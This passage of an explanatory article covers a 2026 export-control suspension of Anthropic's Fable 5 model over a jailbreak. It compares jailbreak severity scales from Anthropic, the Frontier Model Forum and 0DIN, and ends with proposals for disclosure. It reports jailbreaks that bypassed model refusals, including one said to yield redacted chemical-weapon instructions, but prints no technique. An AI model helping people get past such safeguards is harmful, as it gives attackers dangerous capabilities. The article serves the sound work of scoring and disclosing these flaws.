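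Outside observers did not clearly side with either party. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it ironic that Anthropic, after months of warning about models of this class, now had to argue that existing models could do similar things. The two positions are compatible, since the warnings concerned the model's best abilities and the defence concerned a few simple flaws. But the warnings gave officials more reason to take any bypass seriously. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI searched that summer for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor because the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain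 risk, so some observers may have doubted that the order was only about a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure does not cover every variation on the technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

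### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic had already argued that week about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. It said Pliny had bypassed only the model's conversational refusals, not the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Under a broader definition, getting past a refusal is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless, but the choice of definition matters less when jailbreaks are rated by severity.

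Anthropic published a draft of one at the beginning of July, written with its Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
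- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if no repair is possible soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a simple database attack taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

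Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging component used by many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Log4j was present on hundreds of millions of devices, and *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) notes that the flaw received the maximum score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021 when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the severity high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it.

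The example also shows how the new scale differs from CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Anthropic explicitly modelled the scale on CVSS. Log4Shell is still a 10.0 on CVSS because CVSS rates the flaw itself, whereas the jailbreak scale rates what the model adds. An attacker can still use Log4Shell to break into an unpatched machine, but he doesn't need a jailbroken model to find the flaw.

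The finding in the Amazon report would presumably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, because other models found the same flaws. Someone who believed the technique could also reveal flaws that other models can't find would rate it much higher. On the scale, this is a disagreement about the capability gain score, and resolving it would require further testing.

If the baseline moves with other tools, the least careful developer can lower everybody's scores. When a rival's unguarded model will find a certain class of flaw for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find the same class of flaw scores zero. If the rival then adds good safeguards, the same jailbreak becomes more severe although nothing about Fable 5 has changed. Every score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessors compared. Discoverability can also change overnight. Under the draft, a technique that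 a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, but somebody else may find it independently and post it.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scale, avoids this moving baseline by scoring a technique out of ten on how many companies and models it affects, how many forbidden subjects it works for, and how faithfully the models comply. In its example, a technique that works on three of five companies' models and seven of ten models overall, for two of three subjects and with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The score helps show how far a weakness has spread, but a high score doesn't show that attackers gained anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

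### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own jailbreak scale, also for cybersecurity. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware called the scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic helped develop it.

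| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts | Highest if the model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | Zero if the technique works on a single vulnerability | Zero for one fixed action or target; highest for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
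| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Higher if the user needs less effort and skill | Zero if an expert must steer the model; highest if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Discoverability | Highest if the technique is public or nearly so | Zero if finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment; highest if anyone can look it up |

The Forum scores each factor from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two kinds of ease under likelihood, then adds the groups to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it under its ordinary policies and security ratings.

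Both scales concentrate on what a jailbroken model can do for an attacker. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. This matters for agents, because a technique that produces only a rude answer from a chatbot may delete records if the model controls a database. An operator would need to consider both the jailbreak's score and what its own agent can access.

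### Who should judge

It makes sense for developers to assess a jailbreak first, because they have the logs, can test the technique against the unguarded model, and can start repairs without waiting for anyone. But they also have a reason to score jailbreaks low, because a severe one hurts their reputation and may lead a government to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers mostly grade reports against rubrics they don't publish, so a finding that one company treats as critical might barely interest another. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

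Secrecy makes such grades hard to challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that stop them from discussing their findings without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this greater openness to government pressure after the suspension.

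They want developers to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they propose an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, score them consistently, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and allow publication after a limited time for repairs. They base this on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, but his criticism of companies grading themselves would apply no matter who did the testing.

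The government is poorly placed to judge a breach alone. Although it can compel a company to act and may have intelligence that nobody else has, in June it gave Anthropic no written details of the jailbreak, so neither the company nor outside experts could check its reasoning at the time. An administration in dispute with a company also has a conflict of interest, as does the company.

Dividing the work would be better. The developer can begin repairs as soon as it receives a report, while an independent body scores the jailbreak against a dated list of comparable tools. The government would still decide whether to suspend a model, since a score can't determine how much risk a country should accept. But it should give its reasons in writing and share any secret details only with cleared experts. In the Fable 5 case, such a body could have tried Amazon's technique on harder software within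 days, giving both sides a result that neither had produced.
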